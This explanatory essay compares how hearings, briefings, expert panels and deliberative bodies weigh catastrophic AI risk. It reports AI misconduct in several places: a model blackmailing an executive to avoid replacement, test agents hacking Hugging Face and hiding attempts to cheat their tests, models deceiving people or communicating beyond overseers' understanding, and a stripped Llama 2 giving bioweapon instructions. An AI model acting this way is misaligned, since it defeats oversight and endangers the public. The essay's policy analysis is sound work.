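# How legislative hearings, expert panels, consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies handle catastrophic AI risks

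## What the formats are and how to compare them

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes or enables harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or a loss of human control over powerful systems. Most of these harms have never happened and some may never happen, but any one of them would be enormous, and a law passed afterwards would be too late for the victims. Legislators can use records of past crashes to set speed limits, but they have few past cases of catastrophic AI harm to study, so they depend on organised discussion. They hold public hearings, take private briefings, commission expert panels and occasionally put a question to groups of ordinary residents. These formats differ in who speaks, for how long and what they produce, and those differences affect which dangers legislators hear about.

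The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. US senators now face this dilemma. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that AI developers meet a duty of care, meaning that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A month later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* described a proposal from the AI developer Anthropic that would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A senator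 who votes on either idea needs some view of how likely such harm is.

### What counts as catastrophic

Large-scale misuse is one of the three kinds of event that discussions of catastrophic AI risk usually concern. It means that someone uses an AI system to cause mass harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or attacking hospital computers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

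Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A system would need the ability to undermine the people overseeing it, a tendency to use that ability, and a position from which it could do damage, such as access to networks or permission to move money. Failure of a critical system can happen without malice or loss of control, when software that helps run a power grid or payment network goes wrong and the damage spreads before anyone can step in.

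A definition also needs a number, and the numbers in use are very far apart. California put one into law in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53); the legal archive AGORA, in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduces the text. The act covers developers of "frontier models", meaning AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that such a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident, and the incident has to take one of these forms:

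- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere and from lawful federal government activity. Misuse and loss of control fit the act's list of covered risks well, but failure of a critical system fits badly. If a model helping to manage a power grid blacked out a region through an ordinary error, the event would seem to fall outside the act regardless of how many people died, because the model would not have committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

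Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set a much higher threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible such as democratic norms. An accident that meets California's definition by killing 51 people would be only "substantial", the middle level, while one that meets it by causing a loss just over $1 billion would be "severe", one level higher.

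The SB 53 and Delphi thresholds are 20,000 times apart for people and 100 times apart for money, so they also weigh lives against money differently. SB 53 equates 50 people dead or seriously injured with $1 billion, or $20 million a person. The Delphi scale equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 a person. Nobody involved intended to price a life, and Saeri and colleagues concede that their markers for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. But the difference affects how to read expert estimates of "catastrophe". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added a fifth to that figure for a single year, the result would reach the threshold for the Delphi study's top step without any deaths. After pilot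 tests, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial floor from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already exceeded the lower figure every year. Under SB 53, the same increase in cybercrime would not count unless one incident did more than $1 billion of damage.

American lawmakers have settled on the lower threshold. An earlier California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 gave it as more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gave it as more than 50. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, went from 100 or more people to more than 50, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Company thresholds can differ. OpenAI's framework, one of those assessed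 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

No death toll is obviously the right threshold for calling a risk catastrophic. Fifty deaths is the scale of one bad airliner crash, and no industrial accident on record has killed a million people. A reader therefore learns little from "the committee discussed catastrophic risk" without knowing which threshold it used.

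### The formats

Legislatures had ways of learning about dangerous technologies long before AI. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. The US Congress took up the idea in the 1960s, set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. American medicine developed a related practice, in which a panel questioned specialists about a treatment and then wrote a joint statement. *Consensus Conference*, a guide from the British public participation charity Involve, dates this model to the 1960s, though the best-known series, at the National Institutes of Health, began in 1977. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised Denmark's parliament, developed the model further and filled the panel with lay people. According to The Open University's *Consensus conferences*, the phrase "participatory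 technology assessment" caught on among policymakers during the 1990s. It expressed the view that citizens should have a say in regulating technologies with social consequences.

A **legislative hearing** is a public committee session in which invited witnesses give statements and answer legislators' questions. The committee, in practice often its chair, picks the topic and the witnesses. A hearing usually has only a few witnesses and lasts a few hours. It produces a transcript and written statements, and participants don't have to reach agreement.

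**Private briefings** and roundtables are closed meetings where company staff, researchers or officials talk to legislators or their aides. The meetings can last an hour or a day and usually leave no public record.

An **expert panel** is a group of specialists whom a government or research body asks for a joint report or for separate estimates to be combined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a joint report by a team of over 30 people. Its reviewers included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It deliberately makes no specific policy recommendations. The Delphi study collected separate estimates: 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

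A **consensus conference** brings together a small panel of lay people, usually about 15, who study a technology, question experts and write a joint report. According to Involve, the panel usually spends two weekends preparing and then meets for three days in front of the press and public. An organisation with no stake in the outcome normally runs the conference. The panel has more freedom than in most formats because it chooses its own questions and experts, but someone else chooses the subject. *Consensus Conferences*, published by the Australian research foundation newDemocracy, stresses that the government decides which issues go to a conference and how far to act on the findings.

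A **citizens' assembly** is a larger group of residents who learn about an issue, deliberate and vote on proposals over several days. Organisers choose the members by lot (sortition) and balance the group so that it resembles the population. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares twelve models of public deliberation. Its comparison table, which Česnulaitytė compiled from 2020 data, includes six citizens' assemblies, all in Canada and Ireland. They averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings spread over 47 weeks, and produced detailed collective recommendations. The figures cover only processes that a public authority had commissioned, with stratified random selection and at least one full day of face-to-face meetings.

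The political scientist James Fishkin devised the **deliberative poll** to find out what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. Researchers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing material and time in small discussion groups, and then ask the same questions again. Usually they also survey a control group that did not take part. A poll may involve a few hundred people for a weekend. The results are the percentages of participants who gave each answer before and after. A participant can raise a new danger in the discussion, but it will not show up in the percentages unless the questionnaire already covered it.

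| Format | Who convenes it | Who takes part | Time | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative hearing | A committee of the legislature | A few invited witnesses | Hours | Transcript and statements, no joint view |
| Private briefing | Legislators, companies or outside groups | Invited specialists | An hour to a day | Usually no public record |
| Expert panel | Government or research body | Dozens to hundreds of specialists | Months | Joint report or combined estimates |
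| Consensus conference | Usually a body with no stake in the result | 10–20 lay people | Two weekends, then three days | Report on points of agreement |
| Citizens' assembly | A public authority | About 90 residents | About 19 days over 11 months | Detailed recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | Researchers, often with a public partner | A few hundred residents | Often a weekend | Opinions before and after |

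### Surfacing, weighing and passing on

The formats are hard to rank on a single measure, so it is better to ask three questions of each. Does somebody name and explain the risk on the record? Do the participants judge how probable and severe it is, and compare it with other risks and with the drawbacks of acting? Does their judgment lead to a bill, a statute or an official rule?

Weighing is the most demanding of these. One way to do it is to calculate expected harm, as Anterola and colleagues do for misuse. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm that a success would do:

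E[H] = N × P × h

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups a year attempt some attack, that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and that a success kills 5,000 people. The expected harm is 200 × 0.0001 × 5,000, or 100 deaths a year, although nobody would die in most years because an attack would succeed only about once in 50 years. If AI doubled the chance of success, it would add another 100 expected deaths a year. A legislator could compare that figure with other causes of death or with the cost of a safety rule. The inputs are hard to find, however. Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold.

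A report can explain a risk in detail without assessing how likely it is, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does with loss of control. It covers the capabilities a system would need, how the system might come to have goals its developers never intended, and the deployment conditions that would make matters worse. But it describes the risk only as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and it lists the lack of uncertainty estimates among the gaps in the evidence. That fairly reflects what was known, but it gives legislators no way to compare loss of control with a risk such as fraud.

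A format that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. An open discussion is good at surfacing risks. Fifteen speakers can name fifteen dangers in an afternoon, but nobody has time to compare them, and the transcript lists a remote possibility next to something that happens every week. Weighing risks requires a fixed list and a common scale, and both leave things out. Saeri and colleagues kept to 24 categories of risk because finer ones would have overburdened their experts. Their scale had no place for harm to AI systems themselves, so the experts could not rate that risk consistently, and the researchers left it out of the main figures. The ranking also depends on what the experts are asked to do. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their three biggest worries, and twentieth when those who knew the subject rated its severity.

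The report of a consensus conference, as newDemocracy describes it, contains only what the panellists agree on, so legislators reading it may not learn of a grave danger that half the panellists doubt. Legislators can also act on a risk without estimating its likelihood. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature cites an expert report to the governor and testimony from its own hearings, and it names loss of control among the concerns that prompted the act. The findings include no estimate of how likely that is, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

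## Legislative hearings

Since 2023, witnesses at several public hearings have told American legislators about engineered pandemics, runaway AI and human extinction, so hearings do not miss catastrophic AI risks entirely. But members seldom ask how likely these events are, and a remote danger can drop out of the discussion at any step of the procedure.

### From the title to the printed record

The chair, who belongs to the majority party, chooses a hearing's topic and title. Members can ask about other subjects, but the title guides the choice of witnesses, so there may be no witness who can explain a danger outside that topic. In 2023 and 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of A.I." The fourth was about the future of journalism, and the fifth was about election deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings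 of candidates. The subcommittee had no reason to invite a specialist in biological weapons to either hearing.

Both parties then invite witnesses. The majority usually chooses most of them, and the rules of both chambers entitle the minority to call some of its own. The panels are small, as seven AI hearings show:

| Date | Hearing | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
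| 25 July 2023 | Same subcommittee, "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation" | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee, "Winning the AI Race" | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead" | Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Jack Clark (Anthropic) |
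| 3 March 2026 | Senate Commerce subcommittee, "Less Hype, More Help" | Demetri Giannikopoulos (Rad AI), Damion Shelton (Agility Robotics), Brittany Ng (Siemens), Mark Muro (Brookings Institution) |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Chris Painter (METR), Paul Ohm (Georgetown University), Kurt Gaudette (Dragos) |
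| 5 October 2026 | New York City Council, hearing on a package of AI bills | Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, all former researchers at AI companies, among others |

Witnesses can decline an invitation to testify. Altman declined to appear at the "Rogue AI" hearing, according to its chair, whom Liu (2026) cites in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The New York City Council subpoenaed two of its witnesses, which Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, calls rare for the council.

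Each witness speaks for about five minutes, long enough for a few hundred words and perhaps one risk in any depth, and a longer written statement goes into the record. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces an unusually dense statement that is still under a thousand words. In July 2023, Amodei submitted written testimony on three groups of risks: short-term ones, including bias and misinformation; medium-term ones from misuse of AI that had become good at science; and long-term ones from autonomous models that might threaten humanity. He used his five minutes on the medium-term group, mentioning the threat to humanity in only half a sentence and leaving further detail to the written testimony.

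Members then ask questions in short turns, seven minutes each in the Judiciary subcommittee and five in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of the Select Committee's June 2025 hearing, shows how little time that leaves. Fourteen members questioned three witnesses, and the session lasted 100 minutes. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, spent his turn on eating disorders, a Chinese chatbot's privacy policy, chip exports and one witness's diary before he reached a safety test in which an AI model let a man die to save itself. Near the end, Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of its own AI systems, and whether that could create an independent AI actor that every country would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers.

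Written answers and outside submissions go into a printed record, which may appear a year later and can be very long. The record of the May 2023 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes one advocacy group's report that fills more than 1,200 pages. A three-page memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, follows it on page 1,459. The memorandum is formally part of the record, but a senator would have had to search for it.

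The procedure ends there. No step requires members to compare the dangers that witnesses have named, or to say which of them they believe.

### Extinction and elections in 2023

At the May 2023 hearing, the subject changed from catastrophic risk to jobs in the course of one question. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman and Montgomery both talked about jobs, and Montgomery described IBM's training courses.

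Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, returned to the question. He said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, that Altman had never said what was, and that it was "germane to find out". Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he did not describe any. The next questioner, Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, moved on to whether AI that predicts public opinion could sway elections.

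Ten weeks later the same subcommittee went much further. Blumenthal opened the July hearing by talking about human extinction and out-of-control machines, and said he wanted to use the session to write enforceable laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024) records three opening statements that all dealt with severe risks:

- Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that nobody can find in a textbook or through Google. AI tools could already fill in some of these steps, though unreliably, and might fill in all of them within two to three years.
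- Bengio warned about losing control of superhuman AI. He thought human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away.
- Russell said that most of his work in the past decade had been on how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He asked for a kill switch for any system that copied itself or broke into other computers.

None of the four senators who spoke in the first round of questions asked about any of this. Blumenthal asked about threats to the 2024 election because, he said, nothing focuses Congress like an election. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about labels on political videos and about scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and the livelihoods of Nashville's musicians.

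The first round of questions skipped the severe risks, but Blumenthal, the chair, returned to them in the second, when he asked whether countermeasures against superhuman AI were within reach. He later asked about "safety brakes", testing and the release of models that anyone can download. The hearing had time for this partly because only five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended, on a day when many senators were flying back to Washington. If all eleven had used their seven minutes, the first round alone would have lasted 77 minutes. Thirteen senators had attended the May hearing with Altman.

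People who cared about catastrophic risk were pleased. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risks. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to include only a few quotations, but its writer was surprised by how much there was to copy. Neither source is neutral, but both came from people likely to complain if the subject had been missing.

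In two full rounds of questions, the senators never asked for a probability. Bengio came close to volunteering one when he said that, by his calculations, the right regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI appearing by "maybe a factor of 100". Nobody asked him what the chance would be without that regulation. A cut from 10 percent to 0.1 percent and a cut from one in 10,000 to one in a million both fit his figure, but the first would justify far more expensive rules.

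Russell gave the subcommittee a second opportunity to discuss the probability of a disaster. He said nuclear regulators had once accepted a design if its builders could show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and had later raised the standard to a million years and then ten million. He added that the understanding of AI systems needed to set such a limit was in its infancy. Blumenthal then handed over to Hawley, who asked instead where most AI chips come from. A few minutes later, Hawley requested a "back-of-the-envelope forecast" of how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production.

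Senators can evidently ask for estimates, but it is unclear what answers they would have received. Amodei's main argument was that nobody could yet measure these dangers, and that without tests regulators were "shooting in the dark". The witnesses offered dates more readily than probabilities. Amodei told Hawley to aim for having rules in place by 2025 or 2026 because of the biological risk. His forecast was about when misuse would become possible, not how likely it was, and it has held up fairly well, given the biological-weapon safeguards that several developers added in 2025.

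### Which harms the hearings sidelined

Some critics think the hearings of 2023 and 2024 focused too much on the distant future. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six "Oversight of A.I." hearings and concluded that such talk crowds out discussion of the harm AI is doing now.

Leach analyzed 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses, first sorting the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia or government. Leach then did a thematic analysis, marking passages of text and grouping them under recurring ideas. During this analysis, Leach wrote memos on which shared understandings of AI arose in the hearings. The reading drew on Steven Lukes's argument that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be, and on Langdon Winner's argument that assumptions made when a technology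 is new become very hard to undo. Leach found three understandings that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up.

**Great benefits.** Altman told the senators that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not. Leach points out that senators tended to drop such qualifications when they repeated the idea. Academics also described great benefits. Russell told the senators, without explaining the figure, that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which Leach calculates is over 200 times the value of the whole US stock market.

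Some speakers treated AI development as inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of the proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the witnesses at that hearing, Bengio and Russell, had signed the letter asking for the pause.

AI nationalism is the view that American companies build AI that carries American values, and that light regulation is the American way to govern it. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake company DeepMedia, warned against copying China's state-driven model, and Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI that reinforces the values of the Communist Party.

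Leach argues that three claims about AI depend on speculation about the future: that it will one day cure cancer, that it cannot be stopped, and that it must not fall behind China's. If these claims are true, then scams against older people, discrimination, energy use and environmental damage that falls hardest on Black communities start to look worth accepting.

The paper's figures on who testified are inconsistent. Leach writes in the main text that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the appendix and the description of the method both list 21 people. In the appendix, Leach classes eight witnesses purely as technology industry, gives three a mixed label (Marcus, Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher) and labels another two as formerly in the industry. The industry share is therefore between eight and 13 of 21, depending on how strictly it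 is counted. Neither figure supports the claim in Leach's abstract that participants "overwhelmingly" represent the industry. The higher figure also includes Bengio, who called for licences at the July hearing and urged companies not to release more large models.

A larger limitation is that Leach looked for understandings that favour industry and quotes representative examples, without reporting how often each one appeared or how much time went to anything else. The study shows that senators absorbed these ideas, but it cannot show that the ideas pushed present harms out of the discussion. The July transcript suggests they did not, or not generally. Election fakes, phone scams, privacy and musicians' income filled the whole first round. Hawley later spent part of a turn on Kenyan workers who had earned as little as $1.46 an hour screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. Leach quotes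 a remark by Blumenthal as evidence of faith in AI's benefits, but in that remark Blumenthal admits that "we haven't really talked about them much". The complaint that present harms were neglected is stronger for environmental damage. In the May hearing, Marcus mentioned the climate impact of training AI models in passing, while making a point about international rules.

Leach also overstates the effect of treating AI as inevitable when writing that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit its makers' power. Altman proposed licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability, and Blumenthal put licensing first on his list of possible rules. Licensing and testing could delay a dangerous release, though they would not stop anyone from developing AI.

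Critics focused on present harms and critics focused on catastrophic risks are both partly right about the 2023 hearings. Senators heard about both extinction and scams, and asked more questions about scams. The two groups treat each other as rivals for attention, but both are worse off if legislators believe that nobody can slow AI down. Legislators who believe this will discount a proposal to hold back an unsafe model, whether the worry is voice fraud or a pandemic.

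### Races and productivity

By 2025, Leach's third understanding was appearing in the titles of hearings. Altman testified in the Senate again that May, at "Winning the AI Race", on a panel made up entirely of technology executives. Seven weeks later, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

The June hearing dealt with loss of control at length, despite its title. Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which a rogue AI army fights the last humans. Beall, who had helped set up the Pentagon's AI centre, said that the United States was in two races, one with China for economic and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He described the second as "humanity against time". Superintelligent systems, he said, could destroy electric grids, create incurable viruses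 and empty every bank account in the world if they were in the wrong hands and had no guardrails. Clark described a safety test in which Anthropic's model, Claude, learned from a fictional company's emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail him. Clark added that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly under test, and that Anthropic had not seen this in real use.

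Four of the fourteen members who asked questions took up AI that turns on people or escapes their control. Neal Dunn of Florida came closest to asking about likelihood. He said the idea that his computer might use his banking data against him was disturbing, and asked whether he should be worried and, if not, why not. Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt much better. Publishing the research is a reason to expect some warning, but it doesn't show legislators how probable such behavior is.

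One member, Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, did ask how great the risk was that getting safety right would make the United States lose the race. Clark denied that there was a trade-off, and compared safety features to the airbags that help sell cars. Mahnken, a defence strategist, answered "Absolutely" when Johnson asked whether too much attention to safety could slow the country down. Mahnken was more worried that Americans would tie themselves in knots over everything that could go wrong.

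The race also changed what counted as the disaster. Ritchie Torres of New York called for AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, arguing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Beall had just said that humans might lose control of superintelligence whoever built it, but the disaster Torres feared was another country building it first. Members could therefore take superintelligence seriously and conclude that the country should hurry.

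Severe risks seem to have dropped out of the discussion at the "Less Hype, More Help" hearing of March 2026. The evidence is thin because it comes from an unsigned report, Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026). According to that report, three of the four witnesses came from industry, and Ted Budd, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, asked all four whether better access to government data would help them. Muro, the one witness from a think tank, objected to the optimism on the grounds that the country spends too little on AI research. The closest the hearing came to a security warning was Shelton's claim that Chinese humanoid robots have vulnerabilities and send data abroad.

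Giannikopoulos, whose company makes AI for radiologists, testified at the hearing that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year. AI would prevent only some of those cases, and he had a commercial interest in the subject. Still, senators heard an estimate of the harm that AI might reduce and, as far as Legis1 reports, no estimate of any harm it might cause.

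### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of some 10,000 agents took part, and OpenAI did not find out for days.

About ten weeks later, the Senate held a hearing with "Rogue AI" in its title. Hawley, who now led a Homeland Security subcommittee that mainly handles disaster management, chaired it. According to Liu, the incident was the central example, and lawmakers used it to argue that the problem was no longer hypothetical. Painter, whose nonprofit METR tests AI models and had investigated the break-in, told senators that it was an offshoot of a more ambitious scheme by the agents to cheat on their tests and hide it. Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research studies deception by AI models, said researchers were already seeing models knowingly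 deceive people in pursuit of other goals, and called the recent incidents "warning shots". Gaudette, from an industrial security firm, described a failed attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system had steered the attacker towards the controls.

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, described how these events could lead to a catastrophe. He said companies are trying to automate AI research so that AI systems will build their successors while people supervise from a distance and rely on explanations that the AI writes. Misbehaviour like that of July might then go unnoticed until it was too late. In his prepared remarks, Kokotajlo put the chance of such automation at about 50 percent by the end of 2028, but this estimate covered only the first step towards a catastrophe. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, a senator would also need the chance that the automated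 systems have harmful goals, that nobody notices, and that they can then do damage on a large scale.

In the questions Liu quotes, no senator asked for those numbers. Hawley focused on liability, which he put in layman's terms as "if you break it, you pay for it". Gary Peters of Michigan and Joni Ernst of Iowa worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He also asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways that people could not follow. Hobbhahn replied "Minus 12 months," because researchers had seen one OpenAI model do it the year before.

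Five days later, the New York City Council heard estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe itself. It met as a Committee of the Whole, a session of all 51 members, for the first time since 2022. Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, testified that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". According to Gioino's summary, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was, apparently in response to a question from the council.

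Neither man, as Gioino quotes them, gives a period in which the event would happen, so their figures are hard to compare with each other or with other forecasts. Both men had also left their companies in protest at how those companies behaved, and a panel of such people will tend to give higher estimates than a broad sample of researchers would. Still, an estimate of one in three gives a council member something to dispute, unlike a warning of "significant harm to the world."

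The incident may not explain all of this, because other things changed too. In March a Senate subcommittee promised "less hype", and in September another met to discuss rogue AI. The Senate majority and the procedure were the same, including the five-minute statements, but the committees and chairs were different, so the comparison is loose. Coxon's public resignation also came shortly before both autumn hearings, and the New York council met to consider bills that its speaker had already proposed.

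Earlier hearings also show that severe risks can come up without an incident. In July 2023, senators heard about extinction from three eminent researchers when ChatGPT had alarmed the public but there had been no comparable break-in. In June 2025, laboratory experiments made loss of control vivid. Those hearings and the one in September 2026 all had a chair willing to invite people who took the danger seriously. An incident makes it easier for a chair to invite them, and gives members without a technical background something concrete to ask about.

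It does less to change what they want. In July 2023 Hawley's main cause was a bill that would let Americans sue AI companies, and he was still arguing for liability in September 2026, citing Hugging Face as his example. Liability suits past events with identifiable victims and measurable damage. It is a weaker tool against a disaster that could bankrupt the company responsible or leave nobody to sue.

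Incidents also draw more attention to some risks than to others. Agents that escape a test and hack a company provide a small preview of losing control of AI. Engineered pandemics may offer no such preview, because the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. Biological misuse, Amodei's main warning in 2023, did not fit the title of the "Rogue AI" hearing.

Incidents can prompt hearings only if somebody reveals them. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many would never become public. Kokotajlo told the senators that there had been several rogue swarms of agents and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. He said OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate only one of the swarms, with six days on the premises. If legislators wait for incidents before deciding which risks deserve a hearing, the companies that decide what to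 disclose will have a large say in the agenda.

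## Private briefings and roundtables for legislators

Legislators also meet experts outside formal hearings. Members of the minority party cannot call an official hearing, but any member can invite specialists to a room on Capitol Hill. Nobody has to keep a transcript, allot equal turns or balance the guest list. Three such events between 2023 and 2026 addressed catastrophic AI risk, with varying degrees of privacy.

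| | AI Insight Forums | House roundtable | Sanders briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 September to 6 December 2023 | 16 April 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Host | Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators | A House Oversight subcommittee | Senator Bernie Sanders |
| Guests | About 150 people over nine sessions | Company executives, academics, policy specialists | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra |
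| What became public | Guest lists, written statements, leaks | Members' remarks, in a news report | The invitation, and what guests told reporters |
| Severe risks raised | Biological weapons, loss of control | AI hacking, human self-destruction | Rogue agents and "extraordinary dangers", according to the invitation |
| What followed | A policy roadmap in May 2024 | No federal law on severe risks by September | Talks on a safety bill stalled within two weeks |

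### The Insight Forums of 2023

Schumer, a New York Democrat, ran the forums with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 60 senators came to the opening session. The guests included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and union and civil rights leaders.

Although the session was closed to the public, the guests did the talking that day, and senators had to submit their questions in writing. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Josh Hawley both complained. Hawley objected to letting the largest technology companies advise Congress while excluding the public.

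Tristan Harris, who co-founded a group critical of the technology industry, told the room that his team had spent about $800 stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, a model released by Zuckerberg's company, Meta, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find such information on the internet. The disagreement matters because a model that only repeats public information adds little danger. Dario Amodei had taken the opposite view to Zuckerberg's at the Senate's public hearing that July, and his exact words are on record. The exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg is known only because people in the room described it to reporters, so a biologist who wanted to settle it would not know what Harris's team had asked or what the model had replied.

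The session on 6 December was about "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had warned the Senate in July about loss of control, attended, as did Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. The hosts also invited people who thought these fears were overblown, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

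Another sceptic was Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank. In a written statement, Omaar compared talk of "God-like" AI with the old charge that genetic engineers were "playing God". Omaar argued that such language makes scientists look reckless, plays down the benefits of their work and polarises the debate, and that policymakers should remember it is nothing new. The warning about rhetoric is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Amodei's claim about the missing steps in a weapon recipe, for instance, is a factual one that involves no religious metaphor.

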